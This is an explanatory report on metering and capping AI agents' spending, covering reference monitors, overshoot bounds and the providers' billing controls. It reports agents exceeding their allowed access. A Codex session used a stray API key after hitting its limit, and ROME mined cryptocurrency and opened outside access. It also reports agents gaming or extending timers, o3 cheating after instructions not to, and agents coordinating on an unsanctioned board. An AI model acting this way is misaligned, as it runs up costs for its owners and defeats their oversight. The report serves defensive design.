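# Independent metering and tamper-resistant accounting of resources used by AI agents

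## Meters, caps and enforcers: the basic terms

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to take actions over many steps, such as running code, calling online services and buying things. Most of those steps cost money, and the owner often learns how much only afterwards. Independent metering means counting the agent's resource use with a system the agent cannot influence, and stopping the agent promptly when the count reaches a limit.

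A meter counts how much of a resource an agent has used. A cap is the most that an agent, or a group of agents, may use in a stated period. An enforcer refuses or stops use once that use reaches the cap. A ledger is the lasting record of use, payments and changes to caps. Overshoot is the amount by which use exceeds the cap before it stops.

Overruns are easy to document, but their scale is hard to measure. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases, dating from 2023 to 2026, from the public issue trackers of 21 agent frameworks. The largest documented loss was about $2,150, for a single user. Khan chose projects partly because their trackers mentioned such failures, so the cases show that overruns recur but not how often. Larger losses are reported anecdotally. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) repeats a second-hand story in which two agents asked each other for clarification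 for eleven days, until a $47,000 invoice arrived.

The running example is a firm with 20 AI agents, some of which write software, some do research and some order supplies. They share a cap of $10,000 a month, which covers calls to AI models, rented computers and purchases. That averages $500 an agent, but the cap applies only to the group's total, so it doesn't stop one agent from spending the full $10,000 by the third of the month.

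### One paid call in five steps

Suppose one of the agents needs a model to review some code. Model providers charge by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long, with separate rates for text sent and text produced. This example uses invented prices of $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million produced, and the firm has used $9,200 of its $10,000.

1. The request. The agent's software sends 40,000 tokens of code and instructions, asks for at most 8,000 tokens back, and attaches a credential: a secret, such as an API key, that lets its holder incur charges.
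2. The permission check. The input will cost $0.20 and the answer at most another $0.20, so the call needs $0.40 of the remaining $800. The enforcer lets it through and sets the $0.40 aside, so that the other 19 agents cannot spend it in the meantime. This is a reservation.
3. The use. The provider runs the model.
4. The count. The model stops after 3,000 tokens. The provider's reply carries a usage report, and the meter turns it into money: $0.20 plus $0.075. The enforcer releases the unused $0.125.
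5. The ledger entry. The ledger gains a line with the time, the agent, the credential, the tokens, the price and the amount.

The permission check has to use a maximum because, as Ye and Tan point out, the caller learns a call's total token use only when the call ends. A cap that looks only at past use can therefore block the next call but can't stop an expensive one already running. In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an external monitor halted a runaway agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens, but by then the agent had used 56,000, which was 40% over budget. The size of the overshoot generally depends on how fast agents use tokens and how long the count takes to reach the enforcer.

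Even when there is room under the cap, an operation must also pass other checks. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for software that runs agents, requires every operation to pass several tests together, including the agent's identity, its rights over the resource, any human approval and the budget. Passing one test never makes up for failing another. Zhang writes that "a budget does not authorize the operation it measures". For example, the $800 left in the firm's pool would cover a $700 laptop, but an agent would still need the right to buy it.

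The most awkward failures happen between the use and the count. If the connection drops and no usage report arrives, the firm cannot tell whether the provider ran the call. Zhang's software records what it intends to do before it sends anything. After a crash, it marks the outcome as unknown instead of assuming the call never happened or blindly sending it again. A meter can follow the same rule by holding the $0.40 until the provider's own figures show whether the call ran.

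### Three jobs, often in one product

A single gateway, meaning a server between the agents and the paid services, can count, refuse and record. Each of these jobs can fail while the other two succeed, so whether the gateway works is three separate questions.

If the $47,000 story is true, somebody's meter was counting, since it produced an invoice, but the team lacked an enforcer. If an enforcer reacts instantly but reads a faulty meter, it will hold the meter's reading to $10,000, but that reading will not match the firm's actual bill.

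The connection between the two can also fail. If two agents check the balance at the same time, both may find $0.50 left and spend $0.40 each. This is a routine risk when 20 agents share one cap. Khan tested it with agents working in parallel, and the counter overshot in all 30 runs without a lock to make each agent wait its turn, but in none with a proper lock.

The ledger is needed when someone changes the cap itself. If somebody raises the cap to $15,000 on the 20th and restores it on the 1st, the meter still counts correctly and the enforcer still applies the cap in force, so only a record of changes to the cap would show what happened. But records should not determine what spending is allowed. In Zhang's design, evidence can explain a decision but never authorise one, so an entry showing that a manager approved a purchase in March does not permit another in April.

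### A budget in a prompt is a request

The simplest way to limit an agent is to write "spend no more than $500 this month" in its instructions. The agent then has to act as its own meter and enforcer.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sells a much more refined version. A developer sets a token budget for a task, and Anthropic's servers insert a running countdown into the conversation so that the model can pace its work. The feature's documentation, *Task budgets*, describes the budget as "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The model may exceed it when stopping midway would be more disruptive than finishing. A separate setting, max_tokens, does cut off the output, but it applies to each request, and a task may take hundreds of requests.

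Such a countdown also differs from a monthly cap in other ways. A follow-up message as short as "Continue." starts a new turn with a fresh budget, although earlier text still counts while it stays in the conversation. The client also resends the whole conversation with each request, and the countdown ignores the repeats. In Anthropic's worked example, a task of three requests uses 19,000 tokens of budget, but the client sends about 20,800 tokens and the model produces 15,000, for a total of roughly 35,800. A provider that charges for input on every request, even at a discount for repeated text, bases its charge on the larger figure.

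Foster (2026) observes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that an agent interprets a web page or an email with the same machinery it uses for its owner's instructions. A hostile sentence in either could therefore cancel a budget that the owner set by instruction. The practical conclusion is to put cost controls outside the agent's control loop and check them before each call, as Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends in *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*. AWS sells the gateway it recommends for this, so its claim that this helps to prevent agents from bypassing limits is a vendor's claim, though the reasoning behind the advice doesn't depend on the product.

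Prompt budgets can still be useful. Foster wants agents to reason about their budgets, so that one running low on money simplifies the job instead of stopping halfway through. The firm may well want both kinds of control, but it should count only the external one as its cap.

### The reference monitor and its three requirements

Half a century ago, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it worried that a user with a legitimate account and the ability to write programs might turn hostile. An AI agent poses a similar risk because it holds working credentials and writes code, though a bug could cause the harm without any malice.

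Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported an expert panel's view that every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program should pass through a checkpoint called the reference monitor. The monitor compares each attempt with a list of what the program's user may do. The panel required the mechanism that does the checking to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) briefly explains each requirement, and these explanations help turn the requirements into questions about a meter.

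*Can an agent, or anyone acting through it, change the count, the cap, the prices or the enforcer's code?* Anderson's explanation covers alteration by program and by hand, so the question applies to staff too. The answer is yes if one of the firm's agents holds a cloud-account administrator's credential that can edit the cap.

A forgotten API key or a card number saved in a browser is enough to let someone run up a charge without passing the meter. Exempting programs from the meter also creates a way around it. Anderson held that if the check is off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. By that reasoning, a nightly billing script that skips the gateway is part of the meter and must meet the meter's standards.

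*Could a competent outsider read and test all of it?* Unless this requirement is met, nobody can know whether the other two are. Size is a fair first indication. Khan's budget library has about 1,180 lines, with about 225 in the core, and even for a library this small, Khan does not prove that the compiled program always respects the cap. A large gateway product with plug-ins and a price list for every model on the market is much harder to verify.

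Anderson tested the operating system GCOS III against the requirements, and it failed all of them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the supervisor, the privileged core of the system, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the supervisor itself as the checking mechanism would make that mechanism 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too many to verify. The system was not tamper-resistant either, since several teams had already broken in. Any meter is worth testing in the same way, by finding the component that works on the agent's behalf with the checks off and asking whether it is small enough to trust.

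According to the panel, the concept assumes that the system can identify each user, that the premises and communication lines are secure, and that the hardware works. The identity assumption fails in the example if all 20 agents share one API key, because even a tamper-proof meter cannot show which agent spent the money. A reference monitor also does not need to add anything up. Permission to read a file does not depend on how many times it has been read, but a cap depends on a running total, which can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with it.

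### Well-kept records and true ones

A tamper-resistant record is hard to alter without authority, for instance because it sits in an account that the agents cannot reach. A tamper-evident record may be easy to alter, but the change can be detected afterwards, for instance because each entry carries a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one. Neither property ensures that an entry was correct when it was recorded, which is easy to overlook because people who sell ledgers tend to talk about protection.

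Khan warns that if an agent cancels a model's reply partway through, the final usage report may be missing. If the model had already produced 2,000 tokens, a meter that doesn't handle this case records zero while the provider bills for 2,000. The ledger preserves the zero unaltered, so checking its seals would not reveal the error.

Neither of the designs described above can prove that the provider is honest. Khan's cap limits the spending that the provider reports, which equals the bill only if the report is true, and Khan notes that every cost counter on the customer's side shares this assumption. Zhang writes that complete evidence does not prove that the provider behaved honestly. Zhang's records are also not tamper-proof, since an administrator with direct access to the database can change them. Detecting a false count requires a second count of the same use from a source that does not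 copy the first.

### Four resources and the places to count them

The firm's agents use four kinds of resource, each with its own unit.

| Resource | Usual unit | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | tokens in, tokens out | a model reviews code |
| Computing time | processor-seconds, machine-hours | an agent rents a server for tests |
| Money | dollars and cents | an agent orders supplies |
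| External services | calls or queries | an agent runs paid web searches |

Some models produce hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, and Khan warns that a limit on output may not bound them, in which case the $0.40 maximum in the code review would have been too low. One action can also use units from two rows of the table. AWS points out that a call to an outside tool incurs the tool's fee and then the cost of the tokens needed to process the result. For computing time, a rented server usually costs the same whether or not the agent is using it.

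Because the firm's cap is in dollars, every token, hour and query needs a price to count towards the total, and an outdated price list makes the total wrong even when the meter readings are correct. Ye and Tan avoid the conversion by giving each resource its own limit (in their example, 100,000 tokens, 50 calls and $5 of outside costs) and ending the task when any limit is reached. The firm could set limits like these under its dollar cap.

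The meter can sit in five main places. It can be a library inside the agent's own program, as Khan's is, or a gateway that the agent's outgoing requests pass through. The provider of the model or service has its own meter in its billing system. The operating system or the chip can measure the computing time used on the machine. For purchases, the payment network can track the money leaving the account; Khan mentions one payment service that returns a "payment required" error once an agent's wallet is empty.

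## Tracing every path by which an agent can spend

A meter in any of these places counts only the use that passes through it, so the firm needs a list of the paths by which its agents can spend before choosing where to put a meter. A path is a resource together with the credential or machine an agent can use to reach it.

Making the list takes four steps.

1. List every resource that a seller could charge for. Invoices and card statements are the obvious place to start, but free credits and prepaid balances belong on the list too.
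2. For each resource, list every credential and machine through which an agent could reach it, whether or not its work requires that. This includes keys in any file the agent can open, logins saved in a browser, and computers already signed in to a paid service.
3. Write down the meter on each path, and note whether it can stop spending or only report it. On some paths the only meter is the invoice.
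4. Ask who could falsify the count or avoid it. The candidates are the agent, the seller, the operator (the firm's own staff, who run the agents and the meters) and several agents acting together.

A first attempt by the firm might look like this.

| Resource | How an agent can reach it | Meter on that path | Who could falsify or avoid the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | the gateway, which holds the key | the gateway, then the provider's bill | the seller; an operator who edits the price list |
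| Model calls | an old API key in a shared code folder | the provider's bill only | any agent that can open the folder |
| Rented servers | a cloud login that the coding agents share | the cloud provider's bill | an agent that diverts a server the firm already pays for |
| Purchases | a company card saved in a browser | the card statement | the seller; an operator who uses the same card |
| Paid web searches | a prepaid account that refills itself | the seller's own counter | the seller; several agents using one login |

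The first two rows are both ways to buy the same tokens from the same provider, so a list of resources alone would merge them. But if an agent used the old key, the firm would owe money that the gateway's total didn't include. Something very similar happened to a developer in July 2026.

### The Codex case

In *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026), a developer describes splitting a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription and were told to keep working until their share of the job was done. According to the developer, one session reached the subscription's usage limit and then wrote scripts that called OpenAI's pay-per-token API directly, using a key from the configuration file of the developer's own app. The instructions had ruled out the ChatGPT website but not the API, which the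 developer had never thought to forbid.

The billing export lists 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens on a single day, 19 July, all through one key. They cost about $453. The scripts could also call Google's Gemini models, whose key was in the same file, and Google charged for those calls. dev112 can't say how much, because the live app used the same Gemini key and the bill doesn't separate the two.

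Codex's request log contained none of the paid calls. The session had started separate Python programs that made the calls, and Codex recorded only that it had run a script. dev112 found the spending on the billing dashboard. The log was missing 1,917 requests because it had never covered programs that an agent starts, not because anyone had tampered with it. OpenAI could have kept a more detailed record on its side, but dev112 had not switched that on beforehand and had no request IDs when OpenAI's support staff asked for them.

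The account had a $600 monthly spending limit, alerts at 80% and 100% of it, and a $600 cap on automatic recharges. During the incident, three recharges put $329.25 on the card, and the month closed at $812.47, about 35% over the limit. dev112 says the limit behaved like a notification but doesn't allege a malfunction. The limit may have been only an alert, depending on how the provider's billing system treats it.

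All of this comes from one user's account. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that API calls from such scripts are charged in addition to a subscription, and an OpenAI representative said the company was reviewing the case, but neither confirmed what the session did. The order of events is also less clear than the post suggests. dev112 says the scripts came after the limit, yet the transcript lines cited for the first script are at the very start of the file and those for the limit message are at the very end. The session may have hit the limit more than once, or it may have used the paid API before reaching it. Either way, the subscription limit did not restrain the API spending, because OpenAI bills the two separately.

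dev112 first wrote that the key was in the session's working folder, but it was at the top of the code repository, several levels up. A search of the agent's own folder would have missed it. Anyone making an inventory has to search everything that the agent's account, or any program the agent starts, can open.

### A credential is authority to spend

Another user in the same discussion pointed out that "access to a billable credential was effectively treated as authority to incur cost". No manager had granted that authority, but the provider's servers can check whether a key is valid, not what its owner meant it for.

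dev112 now tells agents not to use paid services and to stop when they reach a limit. That costs nothing and might have prevented this incident, but it is still a budget in a prompt. Improvado, a software vendor, describes a similar case in which the company had asked its agent not to use a working key that it could reach. The agent met an obstacle and used the key anyway, at a cost of $1,768 in one night. Over five test runs the key accumulated $4,167 in charges. This is again the company's own account, though it is hardly flattering to the company.

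The spender may be an outside attacker rather than an agent. In March 2026, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was running agents on a personal rented server behind a login page. Because of a flaw, the app let everyone in when the login check stopped working. According to METR (2026), an attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over the next three weeks.

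METR had received those credits for free, so no invoice revealed the theft. Its staff were used to enormous token counts and spurious error messages, and at the time nobody could set a spending limit on that kind of key. Free credits therefore belong on the list. The second column should also cover anyone who can talk to an agent that holds a key, since the agent may give them the key.

The amount an agent can spend with a credential depends on what the credential gives it access to, which may be far more than the task needs. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an operator who gave an agent full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan DN42, a hobbyists' network. Other users estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The agent rented five machines with 48 processors each, along with other equipment, then repeated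 the order several times. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

A limit on model calls would not have detected any of that. Logan Kelly makes this point on the blog of the vendor Waxell about Helicone, a tool that can limit spending on calls to model providers. Helicone measures those calls precisely, but the DN42 bill was for rented machines. If the example firm's gateway held model calls to exactly $10,000 and one of the firm's agents ran up a similar cloud bill, the firm would owe more than $16,500, but the gateway would still show spending within the cap.

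A prepaid balance of $1,000 caps spending at $1,000 only if the account doesn't refill itself. Fortune (2026) reports that a chief executive named Jenkins had set up a token wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out, which he didn't think about until he saw the total. The web-search account in the last row of the firm's table also refills itself, so its real limit is the most the card will accept.

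### The ROME case

In the third row of the table, an agent diverts a server the firm already pays for. The best evidence for this kind of diversion comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on ROME, an agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks in closed-off environments and training reinforced whatever earned a high score.

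Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. This was the team's first indication of trouble. The training metrics, which track how well the model is learning, had shown no sign of it.

The team initially took it for an ordinary security incident, perhaps a break-in or badly configured network rules. But the violations kept returning at irregular times across several training runs, so the team compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its monitoring data and training logs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs for those episodes showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic, which none of the tasks had called for. The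 team also found that the agent had mined cryptocurrency on the GPU chips set aside for training, and that in one case it had opened a connection through which an outside computer could get in.

Identifying who was responsible took both records. A firewall can show that traffic left a server at a certain time, but it can't easily distinguish an intruder from an agent on the same server. The training logs contained the agent's actions, but nobody had a reason to pick out those episodes until the firewall's timestamps pointed to them. The matching times alone might have been chance, but the logs also recorded the steps the agent took.

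A meter for computing time might have missed the problem, because if the team had already reserved the GPUs, an hour of mining and an hour of training would both count as one hour of use. The same could happen to the firm if it rents a test server by the month. For that row, the firm needs some record of what the machine was doing as well as how long it ran.

The team does not say how much GPU time it lost, and the account comes from the team itself. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to questions from Axios, which covered the paper in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. The case is evidence that such diversion can happen without showing up in the usual metrics, but it is little help in estimating the cost.

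### Agents that change the clock

The Codex session and ROME both used resources where nobody was counting. An agent may also be able to make the count wrong. A well-known example is from 2024, when the Japanese company Sakana AI was testing its AI Scientist, a system that wrote and ran its own machine-learning experiments. When an experiment hit its time limit, the system tried to extend the limit, which was set in code it was allowed to edit, instead of making the experiment faster.

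More recent models have defeated timers in less obvious ways. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its solution kept the scoring software from measuring the real running time, so the program appeared to be almost infinitely fast. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which describes tests of that model, reports that in one of them the model did the heavy computing outside the part that the timer covered. The timer was working and nobody had altered it, but it missed that computing, much as a gateway misses requests that an agent makes with a different key.

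Asking a model not to do this may have little effect. On one of METR's tasks, o3 still cheated in most runs after explicit instructions not to. Its rate of cheating was 0.7% on one large set of tasks and more than 43 times as high on another. METR suggests the difference may be because the model could read the entire scoring program in the second set, although harder tasks or different supporting software could also explain it. If METR's guess is right, the firm should let an outside reviewer read its meter's code but keep that code away from the agents.

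These cases involved timers in tests, where a shorter time meant a better score. They show that models will exploit a measurement they can reach, but they are not cases of agents falsifying a bill. The evidence for agents erasing records is much weaker. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone to some degree, but in none did it take effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs. METR believes routine monitoring could have caught them all. Its list relies mostly on what companies have published, so companies may have withheld or missed worse cases.

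Anthropic reported a similar result for a later model, Mythos 5.1. It found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, and no long-running deception or evasion of oversight. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and a small percentage can mean many events when a model is widely used. Still, on present evidence, the firm using the agents should worry about them bypassing its meter before it worries about them altering the meter's records.

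### Sellers, operators and groups of agents

Some of the other parties in the fourth column can easily distort a count because they produce it. A seller that charges by the token also counts the tokens, and it earns more if the count is too high. A gateway that relies on the seller's usage reports would repeat any error in them, so the table also lists the seller in the gateway row, even though the firm owns the gateway.

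Operators can usually change the cap, the price list and the list of programs exempt from the meter, and may do so for ordinary reasons, such as finishing a project before a deadline. They can also add a spending path accidentally, as METR's researcher did by putting an organisational key on a personal server. In the firm's case, if an employee pays for lunch with the card that the agents use, the card statement can no longer be used to count what the agents bought, even if every line on it is true.

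Checking each agent separately can miss things that several agents do together. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board. The incident was not about spending, but it makes it hard to assume that agents working side by side will act independently.

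Suppose the firm gave each of its 20 agents a limit of $500. An agent that had used up its share could ask another to make its remaining calls. The meter would count every call correctly and show no agent over $500, but the first agent would have used more than its share, and the ledger would attribute the extra to the wrong agent. The shared cap of $10,000 would still hold, because moving spending between agents doesn't change the total. The firm should therefore use individual limits only in addition to the shared cap.

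### Shortening the list and keeping it current

The easiest way to deal with a path is often to close it. The firm can cancel the old API key at the provider, which is safer than deleting the file because it also disables any copies of the key. It can remove the saved card from the browser. It can't remove the cloud login if the coding agents need servers, but it can restrict what the login permits. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant whose advice InfoQ reports, recommends blocking expensive types of machine so that an agent can rent only small ones. This reduces the damage but doesn't cap it, because an agent that repeats an order, as the one in the DN42 case did, can still run up a large bill with small machines.

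For the remaining paths, dev112 suggests giving each service its own key and recording use by key. With a key reserved for agents, the developer could have read the Gemini charges directly from the bill. Separate keys would help the firm in the same way, though it would have 20 secrets to look after instead of one.

The list will also go out of date, sometimes because of what agents do. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes a case where an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token, a credential for a site where programmers store code, to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness. If an agent did the same with a cloud key, every program that could read the copy would gain a way to spend that wasn't on the list. A firm should therefore repeat the search whenever an agent gets new access, and compare its sellers' bills with its own counts to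 find paths the search missed.

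## Metering in the provider's billing system

A provider's bill can reveal spending paths that the firm's search missed, because the provider charges for every request it serves, whichever key or machine sent it. That makes the billing system an obvious place to put a cap. Its main weakness is that it is slow, since an invoice only has to be right at the end of the month. An agent can spend a lot in the hours before the figures arrive.

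### From a request to a refusal

The code review from the first example, which cost $0.275, becomes a charge in five steps.

1. Usage event. The provider's servers record that a certain key, in a certain project, used 40,000 tokens of input and 3,000 of output.
2. Aggregation. The billing system gathers such events from many servers and adds them up by project and service.
3. Pricing. It multiplies the totals by the prices, then applies any discounts and credits.
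4. Budget comparison. It checks the month's cost against the amount the customer has set.
5. Alert or refusal. If the cost has reached that amount, the system emails someone, or it tells the servers to refuse further requests.

According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, actual costs typically appear within a day but sometimes take longer. To act sooner, Google estimates the cost of certain services from list prices, ignoring discounts and credits, and compares that estimate with the cap. A firm with a 20% discount would therefore reach a $10,000 cap when it owed $8,000. The firm reaches the cap too early rather than too late, but the cap and the invoice use different totals. Where Google has no quick estimate, it can't apply the cap until the actual costs appear.

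### Alerts, hard limits, prepaid credit and quotas

Providers offer four controls that are easy to confuse. An alert sends a message but lets spending continue. A hard limit blocks further requests once the provider's count reaches an amount the customer chose. With prepaid credit, the customer pays in advance, and requests fail when the money runs out. A service quota is a cap set by the provider on how fast a customer may use the service or how much they may use in a month.

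Software that receives a refusal must be able to identify which control caused it. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists separate error codes for a quota, an organisation's hard limit, a project's hard limit and an empty credit balance. Retrying the request won't help until the credit or limit changes. The firm should tell its agents what to do after such an error, as the developer in the Codex case now does.

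Quotas make poor caps because the provider chooses the amounts. Google's *Billing*, the guide for its Gemini models, lists monthly ceilings of $250, $2,000 and then $20,000 or more, none of which matches the firm's $10,000. Google and OpenAI also move customers to a higher tier automatically as they spend more, so the quota rises with spending.

Prepaid credit is closer to a real cap. But when a Gemini balance reaches zero, every key in every project on that billing account stops working, so one runaway coding agent could shut down the other 19 and any product the firm runs on the same account. Google may also be slow to cut off use, so the balance can go negative, and Google deducts the shortfall from the next purchase. Google offers a monthly maximum on automatic reloads, but manual purchases don't count towards it.

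### How far spending can overshoot

Suppose the firm's spending reaches a hard limit at noon. The provider's meter shows this at 12:10, and the servers start refusing requests at 12:12. The agents continue to spend for those 12 minutes, and calls that started before 12:12 may still finish afterwards. This gives an upper bound:

overshoot ≤ spending rate × (delay before use is visible + time for the stop to take effect) + cost of work already under way

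If the 20 agents together spend $50 an hour, they spend $10 in the 12 minutes. If each agent also has a call under way that could cost up to $0.40, those calls add at most $8, so the overshoot is at most $18.

The rate in the formula has to be the highest that the agents could reach together during the delay, because the limit matters most when something has gone wrong. Spread evenly over a month, $10,000 is about $14 an hour. PPC Land, a trade publication, mentions a developer who reported charges growing by $200 in 20 minutes, which is $600 an hour. At that rate, charges grow by $100 during a ten-minute delay and by $7,200 during a 12-hour delay.

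The last term can also be large. Google warns that long agent sessions and batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests at once for later processing, may exceed a project's cap. A batch of 4,000 code reviews at $0.275 each would add $1,100, before any discount for batch work.

The formula also shows why it helps to combine controls. A quota on speed lowers the spending rate. At the example's price of $25 per million output tokens, a quota of 20,000 tokens a minute would cap spending on that model at $30 an hour, even if every token were output. A limit on each run of an agent reduces the cost of work under way. Both controls reduce how far spending overshoots a monthly limit, although neither would keep the month's total to $10,000.

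Google Cloud suggests setting the budget slightly below the customer's real limit. The right margin is the overshoot bound, so the firm in the example above would set the budget at $9,982.

### AWS Budgets

AWS Budgets, which tracks costs in AWS accounts, needs a much bigger margin. AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8–12 hours apart. At $50 an hour, that interval allows $400–600 of spending. The underlying billing data may be older still, because AWS promises only to refresh it at least once a day, and a full day's delay would allow $1,200 of spending.

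AWS sends an alert about actual spending only once per budget period, when spending first reaches the threshold, so a manager who misses the email won't get another for that threshold in that period. Alerts based on forecasts need about five weeks of past usage, so they can't help a new project in its first month.

Since alerts don't stop spending, AWS's question-and-answer site, re:Post, advises customers to pair each budget with an action that enforces it. For example, AWS Budgets can shut down running servers or apply a rule that denies users permission to create more resources. If the customer hasn't given AWS Budgets the permissions it needs to carry out the action, the control fails open, meaning that spending continues.

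Even a successful shutdown may not last if the servers are managed by Auto Scaling, an AWS feature that keeps a chosen number of servers running and replaces any that fail. AWS warns that if a budget action stops one of these servers, Auto Scaling restarts it or launches a replacement. The formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the stop eventually takes effect. If servers costing $50 an hour reached the limit on the 10th and nobody intervened, another 20 days would cost $24,000. AWS's remedy is a second budget action that removes the permissions Auto Scaling uses to launch servers.

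### OpenAI's hard limits

OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a hard limit for all of an organisation's API traffic and another for each project. Both can apply to the same request. When tracked spending reaches either limit, affected requests receive a 429 error, the standard web code for "too many requests", with a further code that identifies the limit. This continues until someone raises or removes the limit or the next monthly cycle begins.

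OpenAI states that "enforcement is not instantaneous" and that recorded spending can slightly exceed the limit. It gives no figure for the delay, so a customer can't calculate the overshoot in advance.

OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* explains that a spend limit can monitor spending without stopping requests, and that the customer must separately turn on "Enforce a hard limit". The firm could easily assume a hard limit is on when it isn't, so it should check this setting on every project.

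OpenAI sets these limits by project, not by key. An organisation can have up to 2,000 projects by default, so the firm could give each of its 20 agents a project with its own limit, under one limit for the whole organisation. The limits are monthly only, so an agent could still use its full monthly amount on the first day.

An administrator's program can also change the limit. OpenAI's reference page *Spend Limit* lists commands to read, update and delete an organisation's hard limit. An agent can't edit OpenAI's bill, but if it got an administrator's key with the right permissions, it could remove the limit and then run up a larger bill.

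### When the limits disappeared and came back

Hard limits returned on 22 July 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states in its entry for that date that OpenAI "added hard spend limits for organizations and projects", presenting them as a new feature without mentioning an earlier version. The overspending in the Codex case took place three days earlier, on 19 July, which probably explains why the $600 limit worked like a notification.

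In 2024, OpenAI promised that once a project's usage passed its new monthly limit, "subsequent API requests will be rejected". The programmer Simon Willison quoted this text, which appeared beside the limit, in *OpenAI: Managing your work in the API platform with Projects*.

The removal is harder to date because the changelog has no entry about it between mid-January and July 2026, and the other evidence comes mostly from customers. On OpenAI's forum, the thread *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed* reports that the organisation's limit had become an alert without notice. In a later thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer set a $1 budget on a test project, exceeded it, and found that requests still went through. According to the customer, OpenAI's support staff confirmed that project limits now only sent notifications and that the documentation was wrong. In October 2025,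 ea016 posted *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings* on the forum Hacker News, dating the removal to "a few months ago".

That points to the middle of 2025, but users in a thread from spring 2026, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, disagree about the date. One says that project limits had worked until five days earlier, usually stopping traffic a few minutes late, and that a project with a $1,000 cap had since spent $1,800. Another replies that hard limits had been gone for about a year. OpenAI may have removed them at different times for different accounts, though no statement from the company confirms this. Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, dates the removal to "earlier in 2026", which fits the first user's account but not the posts from 2025.

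OpenAI's own wording added to the confusion. The thread *Pricing page* quotes a passage from OpenAI's website in which the company promised to stop serving requests once a customer reached its monthly budget. According to the user who posted it, reaching the budget only triggered an email at the time.

### Google, Anthropic and AgentCore

Google has two overlapping caps. The first, announced in March 2026 in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026), limits a project's monthly spending on Gemini but can take effect up to about ten minutes late. A project spending $50 an hour could exceed its cap by a little over $8 in that time.

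The newer cap, in Google Cloud's billing system, also sends alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget. Each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services are eligible: the Gemini API, Google's platform for agents, and two products for running code. Ordinary rented servers are not eligible. A cap also does not pause the fixed costs of servers and storage that are already running.

A manager could easily switch the newer cap off by mistake. If it stops the agents on the 12th and a manager lifts it so they can finish an urgent job, it won't trigger again until the next month unless someone also raises the amount. When a project moves to another billing account, Google Cloud deletes the project's caps, while the Gemini cap stays in place but starts counting again from zero. Anyone allowed to move projects can therefore remove or reset these caps.

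Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, lets customers limit the steps, time and tokens used each time they start an agent. Such a limit can stop a runaway task, but it doesn't restrict how many tasks start. If each run were capped at $5, 2,000 runs could still use the firm's whole $10,000. AgentCore also has configurable limits on purchases, which AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes as enforced "at the infrastructure layer". That is a vendor's claim, and it applies to payments that go through AgentCore.

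The evidence on Anthropic comes second-hand from Baker, who writes for the software vendor Torii and reports that Anthropic released an Enterprise Spend Limits API on 2 July 2026. The API's scope is unclear from his description, because he groups it with limits on a single run but also mentions a separate Anthropic control for session budgets. A firm that plans to rely on the API should first confirm its scope, period and delay with Anthropic.

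| Control | Scope | Period | Stated delay | Action at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hard limit | an organisation's or a project's API use | month | "not instantaneous"; no figure | refuses requests with a 429 error |
| Google's Gemini cap | one project's Gemini API use | month | up to about 10 minutes | blocks Gemini use; batch jobs and agent sessions may overrun |
| Google Cloud spend cap | one service in one project | month | not instant; varies by service | pauses new use; requests under way finish |
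| AWS Budgets | an account's costs, or chosen services | day, month or custom | updates typically 8–12 hours apart | sends an alert or takes a chosen action |
| AgentCore run limits | one run of an agent | the run | no figure | stops the run, according to Baker |
| Anthropic Enterprise Spend Limits API | unclear from Baker's account | unclear | no figure | unclear |

### Can the firm rely on the seller's meter?

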